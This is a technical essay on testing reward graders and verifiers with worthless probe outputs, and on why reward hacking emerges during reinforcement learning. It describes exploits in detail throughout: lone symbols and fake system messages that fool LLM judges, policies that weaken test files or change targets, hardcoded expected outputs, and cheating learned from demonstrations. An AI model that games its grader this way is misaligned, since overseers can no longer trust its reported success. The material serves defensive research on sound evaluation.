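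Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstates the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. They ran additional tests on kernels that an AI system had written, so the estimate does not measure how often a constant output passes. The main problems they describe are untested memory layouts and input shapes.

A TB-Science task shows how a verifier can make the same mistake in a more realistic setting. The agent has to write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment comes with a placeholder program that always reports the centre of the plate, so an agent that does nothing leaves a program that runs and returns a plausible answer. The official tests use seven hidden recordings of damaged plates and include a check that rejects this placeholder.

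Three of the machine-written verifiers in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted the placeholder. One ran the program only on recordings of an undamaged plate, which has no correct damage location, so the verifier could check only that the answer was a point on the plate. The Veritas verifier altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and allowed an error of 3 cm. The placeholder failed at the first point, and the oracle found all three.

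A checker that compares only totals can also pass a constant output. Agents' Last Exam has a separate checking program for each task, and Zhang and colleagues examined 82 of them. One compares five aggregate counts but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another searches a statistical script for five text patterns without running it, and it passed a solution that had replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers. Of the 82 checkers, 27 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

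CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. To detect an attack that makes a database pause, its checker searched the database log for the pause command without confirming that the command had run. An agent could therefore pass by sending a fixed query with the command anywhere in it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. Testing the checker with a do-nothing agent would not have revealed the fault, because the log would not have contained the command.

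## How is a set of probes built, run and read?

Testers run several different probes on every task because each probe can miss flaws. For example, a do-nothing agent would not have exposed CVE-Bench's flawed search for a pause command, and a blank answer would not have exposed an unbalanced answer key. Testers store the results in a table with one row per task and one column per probe.

### Choosing the probes

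The list starts with the probes that take the least work. Most need only a line of text, but random actions need a running environment, and a constant program must be run against the task's tests.

| Probe | What the tester submits | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No submission | Nothing, or a run that times out | The reward code gives credit for missing work |
| Blank | An empty string, or one space | Empty text matches an empty key, or a judge supplies the missing answer |
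| Punctuation | ":", "{" or an unclosed bracket | The parser or judge mishandles text without content |
| Format only | The required tags with nothing inside | Layout earns credit by itself |
| Constant | "0", "yes", "C", "I don't know" | One answer dominates the key, or abstaining pays |
| Generic opening | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | The judge takes an introduction for a solution |
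| Echo | The task's own text | The grader finds the words it wants in the question |
| Borrowed answer | The correct answer to a different task | The grader checks whether an answer looks plausible, but not whether it fits this task |
| All answers | A list of every likely answer | The grader searches for the key anywhere in the reply |
| Random actions | Valid actions chosen at random | Luck is enough to reach the goal |
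| Constant program | Code that returns one value for any input | The test inputs don't change the correct output |

An example of the all-answers probe, from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is a single reply containing the numbers from 0 to 999 followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a". It passes the WebArena tasks where the grader only searches the reply for a small whole number or a yes or no.

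Pairs of probes that differ in only one respect help show what the grader is rewarding. If a blank fails and empty tags pass, the grader is rewarding the layout. If empty tags fail but a wrong answer inside the same tags passes, the fault is probably in the comparison with the answer key. *TRON* (2026), which describes generated visual puzzles for reinforcement learning, tests for this by submitting a fixed wrong answer in the layouts that training accepts.

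The echo and the borrowed answer change from task to task, but the tester produces both by a fixed rule, without solving any task. A borrowed answer has to differ from the right one, because if both tasks have the answer 4, the grader is correct to pass it.

Some graders need their own probes. For example, OSWorld can be tested with an agent that declares failure on every task, but few other environments offer that action. Wang and colleagues suggest finding such probes by asking, for each input the scoring code reads, what would happen if the agent controlled it.

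### Running them

The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for task in tasks:
    for source in reference_solutions + probes:
        repeat k times:
            env = new_environment(task)
            output = source.run(task, env)
            reward, error = training_reward(task, env, output)
            save(task, source, reward, error, grader_version)

for probe in probes:
    acceptance_rate[probe] = share of tasks that reward the probe
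```

Here, training_reward has to be the function that training calls, with the same answer extraction, judge prompt, time limit and format bonus. A tester who calls only the part that compares answers will skip the code that handles crashes and timeouts, which can also contain faults. In MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, the grader catches any error during scoring and returns no score. Wang and colleagues found that later code does not treat the missing score as a failure.

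The results table should record errors separately from rewards, because a spreadsheet may silently omit a crashed run's empty cell from the average. It should also record the actual reward instead of just pass or fail, since a format bonus of 0.1 can matter in training.

Each run needs a new environment because the grader can change the environment it inspects. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a scoring function in an agent benchmark that originally failed to restore the state it had changed. A probe graded later in the same environment might pass or fail because of those leftover changes.

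A grader that rejects everything also gives every probe a zero, so a rejected probe is evidence of a working grader only if the reference solution passed on the same task. An accepted probe indicates a problem with the grader whether or not the reference solution passed.

The testing code can be faulty too. If it never submits the blank, the blank column will contain only zeros, even if the grader would have accepted it. One way to check is to break the grader deliberately, for example by making it accept everything, and confirm that the table fills with ones. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* applies this idea more thoroughly, inserting seven kinds of defect one at a time to see which ones its eight checks for scoring code would catch. The checks caught the old failure to restore the state, which was one of the seven.

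### Reading the table

In an invented example, an agent works for an online shop. It can change the order database, and it ends each task with a reply to whoever made the request. The grader checks that the database is in the correct state and, if the task asks for a number, searches the reply for that number. In the table, 1 means full reward.

| Task | Reference solution | Do nothing | "I can't do that." | 0 to 999 listed | Unclosed bracket | Borrowed solution |
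|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund a broken lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Count the open complaints (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Cancel an order that has already shipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Merge two duplicate accounts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Correct a delivery address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Total the unpaid invoices (1,250.40) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
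| Tasks rewarded | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

A full column means that one output earns a reward of 1 on every task, so the tester should start with the unclosed bracket. It crashes the parser, and the error-handling code returns 1. No policy can beat an average reward of 1, so if the policy ever produces this output during training, it is likely to learn to produce it more often. The fix is to return 0 after a crash and log the error.

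A full row points to a fault in one task. Task 4 accepts everything, including a solution to a different task, because somebody forgot to write its checks and an empty list of checks counts as a pass. The tester should add the checks or remove the task.

Task 5 would have a clean row if not for the bracket, but its reference solution also fails, because the postcode in the answer key has a typing error and no correct answer can pass. Until somebody corrects the key, the zeros in that row don't show how the grader treats worthless answers.

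The list of numbers passes task 2 because the grader finds a 4 in it. Only one task in this table asks for a small whole number, but in a larger collection the list would pass every such task. Testers should therefore calculate acceptance rates for each type of task as well as overall. An overall rate of 5% could mean that a probe passes 5% of the tasks of every type, or that it passes every task of one type, which a policy could learn to recognise.

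Task 3 needs more thought because the shop doesn't allow anyone to cancel an order after it has shipped, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. Every probe that leaves the database alone passes, and the borrowed solution fails because it refunds the lamp. Task 3's row differs from task 4's only in the borrowed solution's cell, which is a good reason to include a probe that does something wrong as well as several that do nothing.

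The column totals also show what to fix before training. With the bracket fixed and checks added to task 4, doing nothing would still pass one task in six (17%). Fixing this is most urgent if the starting policy averages less than 17%.

### What zero passes prove

Suppose a grader rejects a probe on all 500 tasks tested. If the grader always gives the same verdict on the same output, and training will use only those tasks, the probe's acceptance rate is exactly zero. The rate is only an estimate if the 500 are a sample from a larger collection, or if a generator will keep producing new tasks during training.

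If the true acceptance rate is p, the chance of seeing no passes on n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the tester sees no passes on 500 tasks, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tasks with no passes.

The calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but generated tasks often aren't. If a generator makes 500 tasks from ten templates by changing names and numbers, a fault in one template will probably affect all of its tasks. The sample is then closer to ten observations than to 500, and zero passes in ten gives an upper limit of about 26%.

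A low overall limit can also hide a small group of bad tasks. A limit of 0.6% is below what even a weak policy usually earns on average, but a type of task that makes up 0.5% of the collection could still reward the probe every time. If the probe passes none of twenty tasks of one type, the limit for that type is about 14%.

If the probe earns reward on 2 of the 500 tasks, the estimated rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. Examining those two tasks to find out why is usually more useful than knowing the rate.

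Language-model judges add another source of chance, because they can give different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of accepting a blank on every task. One run over 500 tasks would produce about 50 passes, enough to reveal the fault without repeats. But if the judge does this on only one task, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes 29 runs. It therefore makes sense to run every probe once, then repeat the probes on tasks where a blank passed and on the tasks that matter most. Repeats on one task give evidence about only that task, so they don't replace testing more tasks.

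### How much should doing nothing be allowed to earn?

Researchers disagree about cases like task 3. In their Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 questions for benchmark designers, Wang and colleagues have the designer run an agent that gives empty responses on every task. They treat any score above zero as a flaw in that task's evaluation logic. Zarov and colleagues similarly want trivial behaviour to score about zero. Bathla (2026), in *Navital Gym*, lets agents that read nothing solve up to 25% of the tasks in his six environments, which cover Indian payments, taxes, forms, travel and customer support. Zhu and colleagues set no limit and ask designers to report the score.

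A program can apply the strict rule without understanding the tasks, and the rule catches faults like the missing checks in task 4. It also allows no exceptions, which a designer could use to explain away almost any pass.

Deleting every task that an idle agent passes would remove the tests of restraint. Real agents fail these tests, as DeepSeek R1 did on at least 14 airline tasks. If every training task calls for a change, training never rewards the policy for leaving things alone, and always acting becomes another trivial strategy.

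A designer can also satisfy the rule by asking for evidence that the agent had a reason not to act. Bathla's customer-support grader requires a decision and a reason code, and compares both with a separately calculated answer. In his travel environment, 17 of the 55 trips have no valid plan, and an agent that refuses one of them for the wrong reason fails.

Asking for a reason seems to work fairly well. It removes the reward for silence but leaves a smaller one for guessing the usual reason. On Bathla's 50 payment tasks, three agents that read nothing solved 0, 0 and 2. On the 76 support tasks, an agent that always gave the most common answer still solved 13%.

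Checking the agent's steps can also catch errors unrelated to idleness. Bathla cites TauIndianBankBench, a set of 1,000 banking tasks, where 6.5% to 12.0% of each model's sessions would pass a check of the final records even though the assistant had skipped a required step or made a change nobody requested.

Asking an agent to explain why it did nothing makes little sense for some tasks. An agent that monitors an inbox for one particular message should stay quiet until the message arrives, and requiring an explanation would change the task. The designer can instead limit the share of tasks on which silence is right. A fixed limit such as 25% is hard to defend for training, because the risk depends on how much reward the policy already gets.

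Bathla's public tax tasks also fail to meet his limit, since a "careless" agent solves 80% of them. I would not count this as the same problem, because the agent reads all the documents and makes only two mistakes. Its score suggests that the tasks rarely test the points it gets wrong, not that the grader gives credit for doing nothing.

Reporting the floor is enough for a benchmark, because readers can compare an agent's score with it. In training, reporting the floor doesn't change the reward the optimiser uses. Subtracting the floor from every reward doesn't help either, since GRPO already subtracts the group's mean and would compute the same advantages.

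Dropping a task is best when its starting state already meets the goal, or when people can't agree on whether the agent should act. Otherwise, it seems better to keep the task and change what earns the reward. Before running any probes, the designer should mark the tasks where doing nothing is right, so that nobody invents the justification after seeing a pass. All other tasks should give a do-nothing agent zero reward. Marked tasks should require the agent to give a reason wherever a person doing the job would give one. Marked tasks that don't require a reason should be rare enough that always doing nothing earns less than the policy does.

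For task 3, the grader could require the agent to record that the order has shipped, and the designer could pair the task with a similar request about an order that has not shipped.

### Repairing the grader without breaking it

Each repair can create a new fault, so the tester should rerun the whole table, including the reference solutions, after every change to the grader. Suppose the shop's designer blocks the list of numbers by accepting only replies that contain exactly one number. The list now fails task 2, but so does the correct reply "There are 4 open complaints as of 7 March." A table that contained only probes would show the improvement and miss the new fault.

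A single reference solution may not reveal this kind of damage, because its author usually writes the answer in the form the grader expects. Bathla's payment instructions did not say that the answer had to be a flat list of fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes grouped the fields under a label, and the grader marked them as missing even when the values were right. Accepting one level of grouping would raise the model's score from 26 to 32 of the 50 tasks.

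On a separate set of 75 tasks about failed payments, Haiku scored zero, and 74 of its answers had the same layout problem. Many also contained other mistakes, so it is unclear how many should have passed. In training, a policy that always used this layout would learn nothing from such tasks. Testers should therefore keep several correct answers for each type of task, in different layouts and wordings.

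It also helps to store a few hundred real outputs, grade them with the old and new versions of the grader, and read those whose verdict changed. Scores can change a lot between versions. Between two versions of Navital Gym, fixes to the graders and tasks raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 264 to 315 of 321 tasks and Haiku's from 177 to 205. Bathla warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the pseudocode saves the grader's version with every result.

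After a fault is patched, rerunning the probe that exposed it shows only whether that probe still works. When Wang and colleagues patched ten benchmarks, the original exploits almost completely stopped working, but a new search for exploits showed that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

### What it costs

With a rule-based grader, running all eleven probes on 1,000 tasks takes 11,000 quick comparisons. Probing environments is slower. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, sets targets of less than two minutes for installation and less than three minutes for tests. A do-nothing agent adds almost no time, so at those limits one probe on 1,000 tasks takes about 83 machine-hours, or under an hour on 100 machines.

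If the full table is too expensive, the do-nothing agent and the reference solution should run on every task, because the faults they find often affect just one task. The other probes can run on a sample first. For expensive benchmarks, the audit system that Wang and colleagues published with their checklist samples one or two tasks from each category, with a minimum of five to ten. A random sample of ten tasks is enough to find a fault that affects the whole collection, but about 60% of the time it would miss a fault that affects 5% of the tasks.

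### What environment builders say they do

Several builders describe a much shorter version of this procedure that uses one worthless output and one correct one. Abundant AI requires two automatic checks on each Terminal-Bench task. The tests must fail when nobody has attempted the task (the "NOP", or no operation, check) and pass when given the reference solution (the oracle check). *TRON* requires every verifier to score a correct answer 1.0 and a fixed wrong answer 0.0 before training starts.

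These checks take little effort and catch graders that accept or reject everything. A single wrong answer is a weak test, though, because a grader such as General-Verifier can reject one worthless string and accept another.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a check for tasks with graded scores. Each generated task comes with a dummy submission and a series of milestones, from s₁, the hardest, to s_k, the easiest. If higher scores are better, the builders keep the task only if

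s₁ > s₂ > … > s_k and s₁ > s_dummy.

The formula only requires the dummy to score below the hardest milestone. With milestones at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, a task would pass this check even if the dummy scored 0.7. If the reward gives credit for each milestone, the dummy would receive partial credit for no work. A stricter version would require s_k > s_dummy.

Random actions are the main probe in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of game-like environments. Its builders first ran up to 50,000 random steps and required that no level be won by accident. They then ran up to a million steps and allowed random play to win only the tutorial levels. They ran a further million steps on all levels to find crashes and other rare defects, and used recorded playthroughs to check that the environments behaved the same way each time.

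Random play is good at ruling out lucky wins, but it can easily miss a short exploit. If an exploit needs one exact sequence of ten moves, with five choices at each, random play will find it about once in 9.8 million attempts. A policy that gets partial rewards along the way, or can read the game's rules, might find it much sooner.

Users of an environment need to rerun some of these checks on their own machines. Harbor's documentation tells them to run Terminal-Bench 2.0's reference solutions first to confirm that the installation works, which a do-nothing run can't confirm.

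Zhu and colleagues ask for trivial-agent baselines. Their checklist has one reporting item for these and another for baselines that don't use AI, such as human experts. The short version that the UIUC Kang Lab publishes online gives a do-nothing agent as its example of a trivial agent. Neither item specifies how many trivial agents to run or what score is too high.

An example report for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries, states that a do-nothing agent scores 0%, "confirming the rigor of our evaluation implementation". But the same report estimates that 11.65% of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. An agent that submits no query fails whether or not the reference is right, so the 0% shows only that the grader rejects a missing query.

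## Which exploits do the probes miss, and why do some appear only during training?

A fixed set of probes can miss an exploit for five reasons:

- The set doesn't contain the output that fools the grader.
- The grader changes after the test.
- Each task needs a different worthless output.
- The exploit raises the score of a real answer but earns little by itself.
- The exploit takes actions in the environment that no probe takes.

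Training makes these gaps more dangerous because a policy can write millions of outputs in one run, and they gradually stop resembling the outputs used to test the grader.

### The set doesn't contain the right output

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on ordinary answers, trained policies against them, and then replayed the exploits as probes. In each verifier, a program checked every answer first, and a language model then rechecked the answers the program had rejected. In one comparison, the language model had 1.5 billion parameters and was used either in its original form or after fine-tuning on about 20,000 grading examples.

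Both versions did well on ordinary answers to problems from DeepScaleR, the mathematics collection used for training. The program alone recognised 93.5% of the correct answers. Adding the fine-tuned judge raised this to 97.3%, and 98.3% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct. With the original judge, the figures were 96.8% and 98.6%. These figures give no reason to expect one verifier to hold up during training and the other to fail.

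Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B against each of them. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. With the fine-tuned judge, the verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades for about 450 steps. The rewards then rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy on mathematics tests collapsed. With the original judge, the rewards and GPT-4o's grades did not diverge in this way.

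The fine-tuned judge also failed on two other collections, after about 400 steps on one and 200 on the other, a general science collection. The policy trained on the science collection scored 35.9% on a separate science test, down from 36.4% before training. A policy trained with the program alone scored 41.4%.

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of garbled characters. In one transcript, the problem asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the submitted answer was "{". The judge filled in the missing answer from the reference, writing that the submission was a set whose only element was 0.3 and that such a set is equivalent to the number.

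After the training runs, the researchers extended these two exploits to 13 patterns and submitted each one on 471 problems. The table shows the percentage that the judge alone accepted for five of the patterns, and the average across all 13.

| Pattern | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single symbol | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Random characters | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 21.7 | 35.0 |
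| Fake system message | 1.7 | 32.5 |
| One phrase repeated many times | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 13 | 12.3 | 18.8 |

The ten strings that Zhao and colleagues published include neither "{" nor random characters, so they would not have tested for these exploits directly. They do include "Thought process:", which the fine-tuned judge accepts on 61% of the same 471 problems. A tester using that list would therefore have rejected the judge before training, but without learning what the policy was going to write. Adding "{" to the list would have exposed that exploit directly. Random characters are harder to catch because the judge accepts them on 10.6% of problems, and a test on 20 problems would miss that about one time in nine.

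An average over similar strings can also hide one that judges accept much more often. The single-symbol pattern in the table covers full stops, commas, braces, dashes and asterisks. Its rate of 29.5% is less than half the 63% that Lyu and colleagues measured for "{" alone. Across their judges, a string's acceptance rate differed from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

The replay also shows that a policy doesn't necessarily find the exploits that earn the most reward. The fine-tuned judge accepted random characters less often than nine of the other twelve patterns, yet the policy found garbled text and apparently not the fake system message. The judge may have accepted the policy's own garbled text more often than the random strings in the replay.

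The original judge accepted almost a quarter of the single symbols, yet its training run stayed healthy. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues later trained a smaller policy, with worthless strings planted in it, against both judges on hard problems. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one of three, so the earlier healthy run may have been partly luck.

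The two xVerify judges, which output a verdict without reasoning first, did best in the replay. The larger one, xVerify-3B, accepted 0.4% of the worthless answers on average. In a 550-step training run with it, the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's grade differed by at most 0.004 at the reported checkpoints. This single run is consistent with the probe results.

### The grader changes after the test

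A probe's result applies only to the grader it tested. In the table, fine-tuning raised the acceptance of fake system messages from 1.7% to 32.5%, so a tester who had probed only the original judge would have thought such messages nearly harmless. Fine-tuning also halved the acceptance of random characters, so old results can overstate a weakness as well as understate it. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the fine-tuned judge also saw the question and the original judge did not.

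Graders can also change during a run. A trainer may retrain the judge on the policy's recent outputs, edit its prompt, or use a commercial model that its developer updates without notice. The probes need to be rerun after each change, even one meant to make the judge more accurate, as the fine-tuning here was.

### Each task needs a different output

The shortcut that Helff and colleagues studied differs from task to task, because each task needs its own list of labels. Each task describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the model's answer to the listed trains and checks whether it gives the right labels. An answer that just names the eastbound trains also passes.

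To count these shortcuts, the researchers renamed the trains and rechecked each answer, since a real rule would still work but a list of the old names would fail. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-nano took the shortcut 368 times, GPT-5-mini more than 80 times at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5 four times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it trained these models, so the comparison is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

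Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each. In one run, the verifier checked the labels on the original trains. Its reward matched the reward from the stricter check, which renames the trains first, until about step 250. The gap between the two then grew to about 3.5 points out of a possible 10 by the end of the run. In the other run, the verifier renamed the trains before checking, and the gap stayed near zero.

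Some of GPT-5's answers would also have fooled a hasty human reader, because they had the form of a general rule even though their conditions named particular cars. A probe that copied each task's labels into the syntax the verifier reads could have exposed the flaw. An ordinary echo probe, which submits the task's text unchanged, would probably have missed it because the text is not in that syntax.

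Code tasks can have both kinds of exploit. *Countdown-Code* gave trained policies programming tasks with a few visible tests. One task asked for the largest divisor of n smaller than n. Its visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so a policy wrote a function that always returns 1. A constant-program probe using the value 1 would have found this flaw.

On another task, the visible tests expected 6 for one list and 14 for another. A policy wrote a function that returned those numbers for those two lists and 0 for anything else. No constant passes both tests, so a constant-program probe would not have revealed the problem. But a program that looks up the expected outputs can pass almost any task whose tests the policy can see.

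### The exploit needs a real answer around it

Many judges give a graded score instead of a pass or fail. A policy can then raise its score by adding something the judge rewards to an otherwise ordinary answer. Testing the judge with a blank answer doesn't detect this exploit.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment that isolates the effect. One judge scored each answer on its merits, and a second judge looked for a particular feature, such as a sentence in which the answer praises itself. The reward was

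reward = score on merit + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with and without this reward's bonus for self-praise. On health questions, training with the bonus lowered the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4. On instruction-following tasks, training with the bonus lowered the benchmark score from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without it raised the score to 33.3.

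A blank output earns no bonus from the second judge, so testing with one would not have revealed the problem. A sentence of self-praise with no answer could have earned the bonus here, because the formula adds the bonus regardless of merit. A natural judge might reject self-praise alone but still be swayed by the same sentence at the end of a plausible answer. To find that bias, a tester has to compare the scores of a real answer with and without the sentence.

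### The exploit takes actions that no probe takes

The policies in *Countdown-Code* play a number game in which they combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The policy receives one file with the problem and a space for the answer, and another with the test. It returns both files and earns the reward if the returned test passes, plus a small reward for formatting.

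Apart from any formatting reward, a blank reply or an agent that returns both files unchanged earns nothing. A fixed expression also fails, because the numbers differ from problem to problem. The grader would therefore look sound under these probes, even though a policy can exploit it by weakening the test or changing the problem to fit its own answer.

In one example, a policy had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it had an expression that came to 175, so it changed the target to 175. This exploit earns reward only if the policy both supplies the expression and changes the target to match it.

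Weakening the test takes only one edit and works on every problem, so a single probe could have found it, but only if the tester had thought to submit an altered test file. Making the environment ignore the policy's changes to the test file would fix this exploit but not the other, because the policy could still change the target, which is in the same file as the answer.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes another flaw of this kind, in which some code verifiers accept what a program prints as evidence that it works. A program could pass such a check by printing the expected text without computing anything. A probe that returns a constant and prints nothing would miss this flaw because it would fail the check.

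All the exploits in *Countdown-Code* fit into a single reply. But an agent that works for an hour can take hundreds of actions, and an exploit may require several of them in the right order. Testers can't try every sequence, and random actions will rarely find the right one, as the earlier example of ten exact moves showed.

### How training makes a rare exploit common

Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs are correct, 79.99% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.01% are a worthless output that the verifier always accepts. An accuracy test on a few thousand of these outputs would probably not include the exploit.

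Training then makes rewarded outputs more probable. In a simple model, every rewarded output to a given problem grows by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to correct answers stays the same. The outcome depends on how often the policy could already solve the problem:

| Problem | Correct at the start | Exploit at the start | Exploit's eventual share of rewarded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy can often solve it | 20% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
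| The policy can hardly ever solve it | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99% |

The exploit remains insignificant on the first problem, but on the second it is almost the only thing that earns a reward, so the policy learns to rely on it. A real policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so a habit learned on hard problems can spread to easier ones.

Hard problems also matter more as training goes on, because problems that the policy solves on every attempt no longer affect training. The remaining problems are increasingly ones that the policy often fails, where few legitimate solutions earn reward alongside an exploit.

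*SimHack* reports, consistent with this account, that training on coding tasks ordered from easy to difficult led to reward hacking earlier than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that correct solutions are rare on the difficult tasks at the end, so they compete less with any exploit the policy has found. Helff and colleagues found the same pattern in their benchmark, where they counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

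Training can also make outputs common that the starting policy would almost never have written. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is unusually short, and that one short answer in 1,000 is blank, so that one answer in a million is blank at the start. If training makes 90% of answers short for some other reason, such as a length penalty, about one answer in 1,100 will be blank, even though no blank answer has yet earned a reward. The collapse to "Thought process:" may have begun in a similar way.

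A feature can spread for a while because it accompanies good answers. In the experiment with the planted biases, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They divided the odds of finding the favoured feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, so a ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany success.

On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit favoured words (ratio 1.09) at step 116, a favoured layout (0.86) at step 301, and self-praise (0.53) at step 478. The three biases exploited on health questions followed the same pattern, with higher ratios going with earlier exploitation. The researchers suggest that training rewards such features along with the good answers that contain them. However, there were only six runs, and how often a feature occurred at the start may also have mattered.

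Because the policy changes during training, an exploit that looks too rare to matter beforehand can still take over. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, the only strings that took over were those with at least 1.92 expected rewarded copies in the first step. But in three runs with two planted strings, the second string had replaced the first by the end despite starting with only 0.89 to 1.46 expected rewarded copies, so a tester who dismissed every string below 1.92 would have missed it.

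A training run also generates and scores far more outputs than a tester can check. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per step, or about 3.7 million before the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged, so even a very rare behaviour had many chances to appear. In *SimHack*'s experiments, generating more attempts per task could make hacking start earlier, which would be expected if the extra attempts uncover rare exploits.

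A short trial run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe. If Helff and colleagues had stopped at step 200, they would have seen no gap between their two checks. They also tested two versions of a larger Olmo model. The earlier version took no shortcuts on the 1,000 tasks. Longer reinforcement learning with a similar method led the later version to take a small number, 13.

### What the policy already knows

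Whether a policy finds an exploit also depends on its earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, the policies first learned from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers collected about 16,000 of its attempts at the number game and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes altered the test. Those attempts passed too, so about 1.2% of the examples, or fewer than 200, demonstrated cheating.

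Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when the researchers used reinforcement learning alone. After they fine-tuned it on examples that included cheating, it still almost never cheated at first, but it learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. When the researchers repeated the training without the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero. Both runs used the same environment and grader, so testing the grader alone could not have distinguished them.

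Sampling the fine-tuned policy just before reinforcement learning would not have given much warning either, because the policy almost never cheated. A tester would have had to examine the fine-tuning data or draw a very large sample.

The demonstrations also seem to have affected how the policy cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always weakened the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and altered the target. The two Qwen models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause.

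Not every model learned to cheat from the demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and several smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three small models 2,000 examples each and varied only the share that showed cheating. With 5% cheating examples, the models began cheating later than with 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three cases.

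Models can learn an exploit during training after reading descriptions of it, without seeing demonstrations. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models read synthetic documents about a coding environment and how it ran its tests. They then went through reinforcement learning with a prompt that didn't mention reward hacking, and all four learned to hack. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the test run early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly altered the test configuration.

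Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploits in the number game but not in this experiment, so its resistance was not a general property of the model, although the experiments differ in both the environment and how the model learned about the exploits. The choice of exploit is just as hard to predict, because models with the same kind of information ended up using different ones. A tester who blocked the exploit one model used most could leave open the one the next model would use most.

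Cheating learned in one environment can also carry over to another. After training on the number game, the policies in *Countdown-Code* attempted short Python tasks from HumanEval, a public benchmark. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain. The policies mostly cheated by copying expected outputs into their code, a different method from the one they had learned in the game.

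### What a failed shortcut leaves open

Language researchers encountered the same problem with tests of their datasets. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers found that models trained on the hypothesis alone did far better than chance, which showed that the data contained unintended clues, such as words that writers might use mainly in contradictions.

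A dataset can be flawed even when a model given only part of the input fails on it, though some researchers took such failures as a sign that the dataset was sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model given only the hypothesis can't beat chance, because identical hypotheses have all three labels, but a model given both sentences can copy the label from the premise without understanding either.

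A model that saw only the premise would expose that trick, so they built a second dataset in which each sentence contains a code word and only the two words together identify the label. If the premise contains A, the label is "implies" when the hypothesis contains B, "contradicts" when it contains F, and "neither" when it contains D. The full dataset is trivially easy, but testing each sentence separately doesn't reveal this.

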